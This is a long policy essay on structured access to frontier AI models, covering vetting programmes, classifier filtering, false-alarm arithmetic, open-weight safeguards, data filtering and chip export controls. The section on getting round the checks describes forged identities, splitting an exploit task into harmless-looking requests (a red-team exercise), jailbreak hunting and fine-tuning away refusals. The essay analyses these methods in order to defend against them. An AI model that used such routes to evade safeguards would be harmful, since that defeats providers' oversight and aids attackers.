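Holding back part of the information works badly, because any amount of know-how that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't run the chatbot at all unless they found a replacement online, and then they could make it write anything.

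Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model, for what, and which requests it will answer. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from evading those rules by altering the model or building their own copy. Keeping the weights on a server provides most of this second kind of control, and limiting the number of questions makes it harder to distill a copy from the model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. OpenAI treated extracting keywords as safe, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

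### What happens to a request

Suppose someone who protects a hospital's computers wants a model's help with a suspected break-in. The provider first checks the account. OpenAI requires individual applicants to its cybersecurity programme to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, which is harder to steal or share than a password. Anthropic uses a contractor, Persona, to collect an identity document and a selfie, and does not accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents.

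The applicant then states a purpose. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills and the work it wants to do. Approval covers only systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A provider can check that the organisation exists, but it mostly has to trust what the applicant says about future use.

When a user sends a request, classifiers (AI systems that sort text into categories) determine whether it is allowed. Anthropic does this in two stages for computer security. A probe, which reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic and picks out anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and Anthropic's system uses both results to determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks in which the model acts by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

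If the classifiers flag a request, the provider can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. The provider also keeps a record. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models in June 2026, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. If reviewers find abuse, the provider can suspend the account and warn other companies or the police.

Even for approved users, the looser rules under Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, are off by default. An administrator has to turn them on for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to turn them on before making a request.

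### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable is for the general public, and Claude Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. When the company launched the first pair in June, Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. It did the same with suspected distillation.

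As a result, the public gets a newer model for most subjects and an older one for hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers flag them so consistently. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which most customers receive. Attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version, but people who analyse malware usually have only that version too, so the rule also blocks some defenders.

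At first, Mythos 5 went only to the partners in Project Glasswing. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams could apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber programme has two levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Each organisation applies once, and Anthropic decides which level it gets and usually aims to reply within seven business days. By default, approval covers only the organisation's own security work, and using the model to serve customers requires a separate application.

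Approval unlocks only dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, and not prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The security company Cycode, which joined the programme, makes this distinction.

### Astra and Daybreak

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that Daybreak customers got OpenAI's new model first. Other customers now get it with standard safeguards. Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, reduces refusals on several OpenAI models but not on Astra. Daybreak Red reduces them on Astra as well, and adds models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is only for businesses, with a few exceptions.

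Blue and Red access differ much more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available with Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model was also trained to refuse such requests.

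The model therefore rarely refuses Red users, and OpenAI relies mainly on choosing the right organisations and monitoring them afterwards. If a criminal gets through the vetting, the model is unlikely to stop them.

| | Anthropic: Fable and Mythos | OpenAI: Astra and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Vetted security organisations and life scientists | Blue: individuals and organisations doing authorised defence. Red: approved businesses |
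| What approval unlocks | Mythos, with looser safeguards for the user's field | Blue: fewer refusals, but not on Astra. Red: fewer refusals on Astra, and special cyber models |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Appeals | Anthropic can review identity records for an appeal | A reply on OpenAI's forum ruled out appeals |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others, and says no contract or purchase guarantees approval. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a rejected applicant received a reply that verification "does not support retries or appeals" at that time. The applicant suspected a bug because the page kept prompting them to try again. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but mistaken rejections are hard to correct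 without appeals. Complaining about a single request is easier, since OpenAI asks approved users to send its support staff the error message and a short description of the task.

### Access for biologists

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of these questions. Anthropic defended the block in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) by explaining how hard it is to tell beneficial biology from harmful biology. For example, scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. The broad block let Anthropic release the model to everybody else weeks or months earlier.

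On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier switched biology requests to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often. Patients could now ask Fable about their laboratory results, and students could ask about cells. But requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that professionals couldn't yet use Fable for biology research or drug development.

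These professionals can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos and some other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cyber safeguards. This design is sensible because virologists rarely need to break into computers, and a criminal who took over a virologist's account would gain less than if both were lifted.

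### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gets 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

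In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = *h* × *d* ÷ (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

The table keeps detection at 99 per cent and changes the other two numbers.

| Harmful requests among 10 million | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are correct |
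|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100,100 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 109,800 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.01% |

These numbers explain why a provider gives a weaker answer instead of suspending everyone it flags. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags in the first row would take about a thousand people working eight hours a day. The numbers also support looser filters for approved users. If vetting removes nine-tenths of the harmful requests, as in the last row, only one flag in 10,000 is correct, and the filter mostly obstructs people the company has already approved.

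A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it will reduce the 100,100 flags to about 1,100. But both may wrongly flag a question about growing a virus for a vaccine, so the real improvement will probably be smaller.

A record of the whole account is more useful than any single flag because an attack usually takes many requests. Even if a classifier catches only half of the harmful ones, the chance of making 20 without a flag is about one in a million. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of an ordinary user's requests, that user will usually get no flags in 20. But it may also flag nearly every request from a vaccine researcher, so someone still has to look at what the user is doing.

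### Published error rates

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards took effect in less than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure counts correct decisions and mistakes together, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, although most were probably mistakes or very cautious blocks if harmful use is rare. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the safeguards affect users, since a toxicologist might meet them every day even if a novelist never notices them.

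Anthropic reports that, on Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent of harmless questions on sensitive subjects and handled 99.53 per cent of harmful requests safely. But Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in the real service, so they measure only how the model itself responds. People who use Fable for security or biology will see more refusals than this.

Anthropic gives less detail about the classifiers. They got a perfect score for detecting harmful cyber requests in its own test, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle requests that nobody at the company has thought of. They blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's.

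Users' reports suggest that false alarms were a burden for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on models from several companies. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool. The safeguards blocked the request as a likely violation of Anthropic's rules.

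### How people get round the checks

Someone can get an account with a stolen or forged identity, and a photograph with a selfie will not always reveal it. A security key makes it harder to take over an approved account remotely. Neither measure helps against a real, employed scientist who has a bad purpose, or whose government has one. Anthropic warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so the company can't leave this judgement to the model.

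An approved user can also pass answers to somebody else. OpenAI forbids resale and doesn't let customers build Daybreak into products for outsiders. For GPT-6 Cyber, it accepts programmed requests only from network addresses on an approved list. This should stop resellers from letting strangers send their own requests through a shared account, but it can't stop an employee from emailing an answer to a friend.

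Splitting up the work is a harder problem, because each part may really be harmless. Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards by trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, they divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and never told Fable the overall aim. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only with the help of a less capable model, which did the steps that Fable would have blocked.

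Anthropic expects that less capable models than Fable could have achieved about the same. This is plausible for well-known flaws but may be less true of new and difficult ones, where the innocent-looking parts might be the ones that need the better model. The 30-day record gives Anthropic a chance to connect the parts, but not if an attacker spreads them over several accounts or companies.

Users can also try to find a jailbreak that works on everything. Testers in a reward scheme found none for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can react before anyone uses them widely.

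Users can switch to an open-weight model when filters block them, as the defenders at Hugging Face did. Once an open-weight model can do what a filter blocks, the filter mainly inconveniences honest customers, so providers should review each restriction whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. Anthropic already upgrades the weaker model that answers blocked questions. Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 in August.

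### Privacy and exclusion

Screening works better the more a company knows about its users. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at the user data it retains, deletes nearly all of that data after 30 days, and doesn't train models on it. Even with these limits, the retention may be unacceptable to a hospital or a company with an unpublished invention. Anthropic is developing a system that automatically monitors records in the customer's own storage. That would solve much of the problem for large organisations, but individuals don't usually have such storage and would still have to trust the provider.

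The checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A foreign hospital may run the same software as an American one and need the same repairs. Someone whose only ID is a temporary paper document can't pass Anthropic's identity check.

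Money can also limit access. Daybreak Red excludes freelancers, who may do the same work as a business customer. According to a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic's programme was open there to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. Anthropic has tried to reduce the cost for researchers. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers a year of Claude, free or at a discount, to 10,000 of them. It also offers free credits for research, after a biosecurity assessment and a decision that is final. Cheaper access helps poor laboratories, but it doesn't lift the safeguards on virology.

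### Private control and the power to withdraw access

A company that screens biologists decides, in effect, who may do some kinds of research with the best tools. Anthropic also has an interest in these decisions. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built its own laboratory and plans its own drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery. This doesn't show that Anthropic has ever turned down a competitor, but a drug company that was refused access would have good reason to want someone outside Anthropic to review the decision.

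Shevlane anticipated this objection. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also argued that open release doesn't really spread power, because it gives everyone the freedom to use a technology but no say in how others use it. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't help a scientist who only wants to use the technology.

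In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of AI, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with public bodies instead of companies deciding who may use each. An independent body would be a better judge than a company with its own drug programme. But the highest tier would reserve whole frontier models for vetted organisations, so the public would lose Fable even for translating letters or fixing a spreadsheet. Fable and Mythos show that a provider can restrict a few subjects and leave the rest open. A more proportionate policy would keep that arrangement and let an outside body set the criteria and hear appeals.

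Despite these drawbacks, the provider of a hosted model can withdraw access, which a developer can no longer do after publishing the weights. Anthropic could block almost all biology in June, relax the rule in August, and still tighten it again if something went wrong. That is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous abilities on hosted models while nobody knows how people will use them.

The same power makes hosted access less dependable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch, although their users had done nothing wrong, and it needed the government's approval to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. A hospital that relies on a hosted model for its security therefore needs a fallback, such as an open-weight model on its own computers.

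## Safeguards for weights that will be published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how people use the model. Before then, it can decide what the model learns, how well it resists retraining, how capable it is and how long it stays on a server before release. The developer has to make these decisions without knowing who will download the model or how they will change it.

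### Refusals that users can remove

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download a model can remove the refusals with further training. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025. People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while training it for a harmless task.

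Removable safeguards may still stop casual misuse. Someone who asks for help with something harmful out of anger or curiosity may give up when the model refuses, and many people only use the version that an app or hosting company offers. To get around the refusal, they would have to find a modified version and a computer that can run it, which is hard for a model as large as Kimi K3. It is unclear how many people this deters, since Commey's figure of 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse is an assumption.

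This probably helps most against quick misuse, such as writing threats or a crude scam. Somebody prepared to spend months growing a virus won't give up because finding an unrestricted model takes an afternoon. People who want a modified model badly enough evidently find one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

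### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can greatly understate its capabilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to be better at biology, it scored higher than the experts, who got roughly 20 per cent.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss. The company assumed an attacker who had good technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Using its own training methods, OpenAI modified the model as such an attacker might. It made one version that no longer refused requests, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. It published none of these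 versions. It didn't test for self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which is similar to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

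OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release, but gpt-oss clearly beat all three existing open-weight models on a new test of practical troubleshooting.

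The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every model failed on OpenAI's simulated networks unless it got hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises. It often failed because it managed its time badly or misused its tools, and general improvements in AI could fix those weaknesses. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks.

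OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High, and the company published gpt-oss.

OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and an attacker might be able to teach the model the dangerous material OpenAI filtered out.

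METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of METR's 17. It didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. The review also didn't cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for good reasons and publishes the result. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were.

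### Does the acceptable level creep upwards?

The case for publishing gpt-oss rested partly on how capable other open models already were. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this comparison is a "moving target", which weakens any test based on marginal risk. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and society could not cope with a public model that scores above 60 (these numbers are invented). Developers allow themselves to publish any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model. Each release can raise the limit for the next one by 3 points, so the seventh could score 61, which a fixed limit of 60 would prevent. If a careless rival publishes a model that scores 65, the comparison rule lets other developers publish models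 that score up to 68.

For this reason, OpenAI's study recommends that developers also consider absolute risk. The company did so for gpt-oss by asking whether the model could reach the High capability level, so the objection applies more strongly to comparison as a general rule than to this decision. But outsiders can't check that a limit has stayed fixed if they don't know what it is, so METR's complaint is more serious than it may sound.

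The reasoning behind the gpt-oss decision may not hold for the next strong open model. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. That was over a year ago, and open-weight models normally trail the frontier by less than that, so a leading one could well be above the High threshold, which gpt-oss stayed below. Its developer could then defend publication only by pointing to other open models.

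### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they process huge amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

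A simple filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of documents in the main training stage and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training and did not lower the models' scores on tests of unrelated knowledge.

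The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the best of the added safeguards.

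This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05 per cent of the original training text, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The harmless material they used, together with its tests, had cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require more expertise. The need for expertise might stop an amateur, but a state weapons programme already has experts.

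Removing whole documents also throws away a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant words and passages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model was about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering worked better on larger models.

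OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered some hazardous text out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data hadn't been cut in the same way.

| Experiment | Largest model | What the developer removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | About 120 billion parameters | Some hazardous text, and half of several biology datasets | No clear loss of biology skill |
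| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 9% of documents | Chance-level answers on the harder test |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and passages | Medical skill equivalent to 1/7,000 of the computing |

A likely explanation is that half of a large biology dataset still contains most of the same facts. If so, a developer has to remove nearly everything on a subject for filtering to have much effect. The experiments that removed that much used very small models. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses.

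### Knowledge that users supply later

Filtered models can still use dangerous information that somebody gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool might find such passages by itself. They point out that a person with the same tool could also find them, so the model might add little. But the person might not understand the passages, and a capable model could explain them or adapt them to the person's situation.

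Filtering a subject out of a model's training data may still make the model worse at searching for information about it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for information in their field better than novices do, but they know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. It is therefore unclear how much filtering would weaken a strong model that can search the web.

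Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to filtered models, the models could no longer make good use of the supplied passages. But no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the information.

The same limitation could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give only verified biologists access to a database containing it. Everyone else would use the model without the database.

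Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model trained without any information about attacks would have been little use to the investigators at Hugging Face. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on tendencies such as producing abusive text, which requires no specialised facts.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to make a model that has already learned something dangerous resist retraining. Developers of such methods often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack these models, even the best resist for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim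 is to make removing safeguards expensive.

Teaching a model false information about weapons hasn't worked well either. When O'Brien and colleagues tried it, their models often got better at the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts taught the models enough about the subject to guess answers.

No standard test exists for how well a model resists tampering. A defence may stop one kind of modification and fail against another, and testing against every kind is too expensive. Developers could therefore pass a narrow test with superficial safeguards. Published models are also hard to trace. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights, but with current methods, ordinary modifications often erase it.

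Casper and colleagues also looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, but only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests against tampering. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them. In 2026, Z.AI did release a model, GLM-5.3, in stages.

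### Waiting, or publishing something weaker

A developer can run a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, see how people misuse it, and cancel publication if the results are bad. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss models this way, and people were later downloading the larger one over three million times a month.

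During the hosted stage, the developer can also let outsiders retrain the model on its servers. Providers normally try to block harmful retraining, but Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing to publish may want to allow it. People will be able to do it anyway once they have the weights, and allowing it earlier lets the developer learn from the attempts while it can still change its plans.

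Testing a model before publishing its weights only works as a safeguard if the developer is willing to cancel publication. Moonshot had already promised a date for Kimi K3's weights, and it published them only four days after the official test results. That is hardly enough time to repeat a worrying test, let alone retrain a model of that size. A developer would do better to set the date after seeing the results.

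A developer can also split a model, so that users download most of it while the rest stays on the developer's server. The developer can then still cut people off. But every answer requires communication between the two parts, which makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

The simplest safeguard is to publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one hosted, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3. This doesn't depend on anyone leaving the model's built-in safeguards in place. The published model has to stay below the dangerous level even after other people improve it, so worst-case testing matters even for a modest release. The disadvantage is that independent researchers and companies that can't send their data to a provider have to work with a weaker model.

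### Publication by tested danger

*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that test results should determine how openly a developer can release a model. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox" without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous even for these restricted forms of access.

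Under the proposal, national AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and testing methods, together with specialists in fields such as biology. The institutes could also work with intelligence agencies and turn classified findings into guidance that doesn't reveal secrets. A developer could publish a model only if there was credible evidence that the risks were manageable, so uncertainty would count against publication.

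Deciding how much evidence is enough is difficult. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If institutes demanded proof of safety, they would have to block every strong model. Zhang recommends specifying the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before the tests begin. An institute could then test whether a retrained model would help, say, one science graduate with $10,000 and six months. A pass would not show whether the model could help a state laboratory, but people could tell what the institute had ruled out.

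The approved-download tier looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because one dishonest or careless researcher could put the weights online, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Approved downloads therefore make sense only for models whose leak would be tolerable, and more dangerous models should stay in the sandbox.

### When a rival publishes anyway

A company can withhold a model as too dangerous while a competitor publishes one that seems just as capable. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and considered a possible risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks.

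General benchmarks don't show whether R1 was as useful for making weapons. Any developer that wanted to publish its own model after a rival's release would face the same uncertainty. If a leading American developer had judged Kimi K3 equal to its own model based on general scores, and published that model in response, it would have given attackers a much stronger tool than Kimi K3 for exploiting software flaws.

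When a rival publishes a model's weights, a developer should run new tests before deciding whether to publish its own. It should train both models in the same way to be as dangerous as possible, then compare them on the dangerous skill in question. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, withholding the developer's model protects very little, and publishing it would at least give law-abiding users more choice. If the rival's model is less dangerous, the developer still has a good reason to wait, even if it loses customers.

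One developer's data filtering also stops protecting the public once someone else publishes an equally capable model without it, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job. Laws that require testing could spread better practices, but they would have to cover developers in every country that can build such a model.

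## Government control of chips, weights and releases

Some governments control technology that AI developers in other countries need, although none can regulate every developer in the world. American export rules cover most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the strongest open-weight models come from companies under Chinese law. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to apply export law to AI models and the computing power they require. The European Union has instead imposed legal obligations on any company that offers a powerful model in its market.

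### Where a government can intervene

| Point of control | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large training runs and large hosting services | Smuggled chips, chips from other makers, and people who only run a finished model |
| Distillation | Companies that copy a hosted model through false accounts | Answers they already hold, and copying from published models |
| Publication of weights | The next model from a developer in that country | Models already published, and developers abroad |
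| Cloud hosts | Customers who rent servers | Organisations with their own hardware, and hosts abroad |
| Tests before release | Dangers that testers know how to measure | Abilities that other people add later |
| Orders about users | Accounts on hosted models | Impostors, and everyone who uses open weights |

Limits on chips can slow a developer long before it has a dangerous model, while an order restricting who may use a model can take effect the day it is issued. Once a developer has published a model's weights, almost the only control left is regulating the cloud companies that host it. That control matters most for very large models such as Kimi K3 and much less for smaller models distilled from it.

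Governments can also make distillation riskier by fining companies that copy a rival's model or stopping them from buying chips. The rival can only close the accounts used for copying. Governments still need proof that the copying happened.

### Chips and rented computing power

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips legally, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there served customers in China.

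A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, now requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

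Chip controls with that limit can keep a company from building a frontier model without stopping a criminal group from using one. If 750 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold that China's draft export rules use to identify advanced models. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so the same 750 could run about eleven copies.

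National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre needs permission to start serving a restricted company above the limit, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how the centre checks its customers. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the buyer is American.

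A company could try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. This should work for separate experiments but not for one large training run, because the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads. A company that hid its ownership would be harder to catch. The rule also has little effect on Chinese chips, such as the Huawei chips Zhipu says it used for GLM-5.2.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no chips, software or technology. BIS had also asked Congress for a law to extend its powers over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had them. It now claims that its 2023 rule covered such sales all along.

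The November rule also formally removed a control on exports of model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. Nobody had enforced the control, and it did not cover published weights. The United States therefore ended 2026 with detailed controls on computing power but no general export rule for weights.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick briefly controlled two AI models. On 12 June 2026 he sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreigner access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans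 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) names Amazon among the companies that raised the alarm. Lutnick's letter described the danger as military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, not from a phone call.

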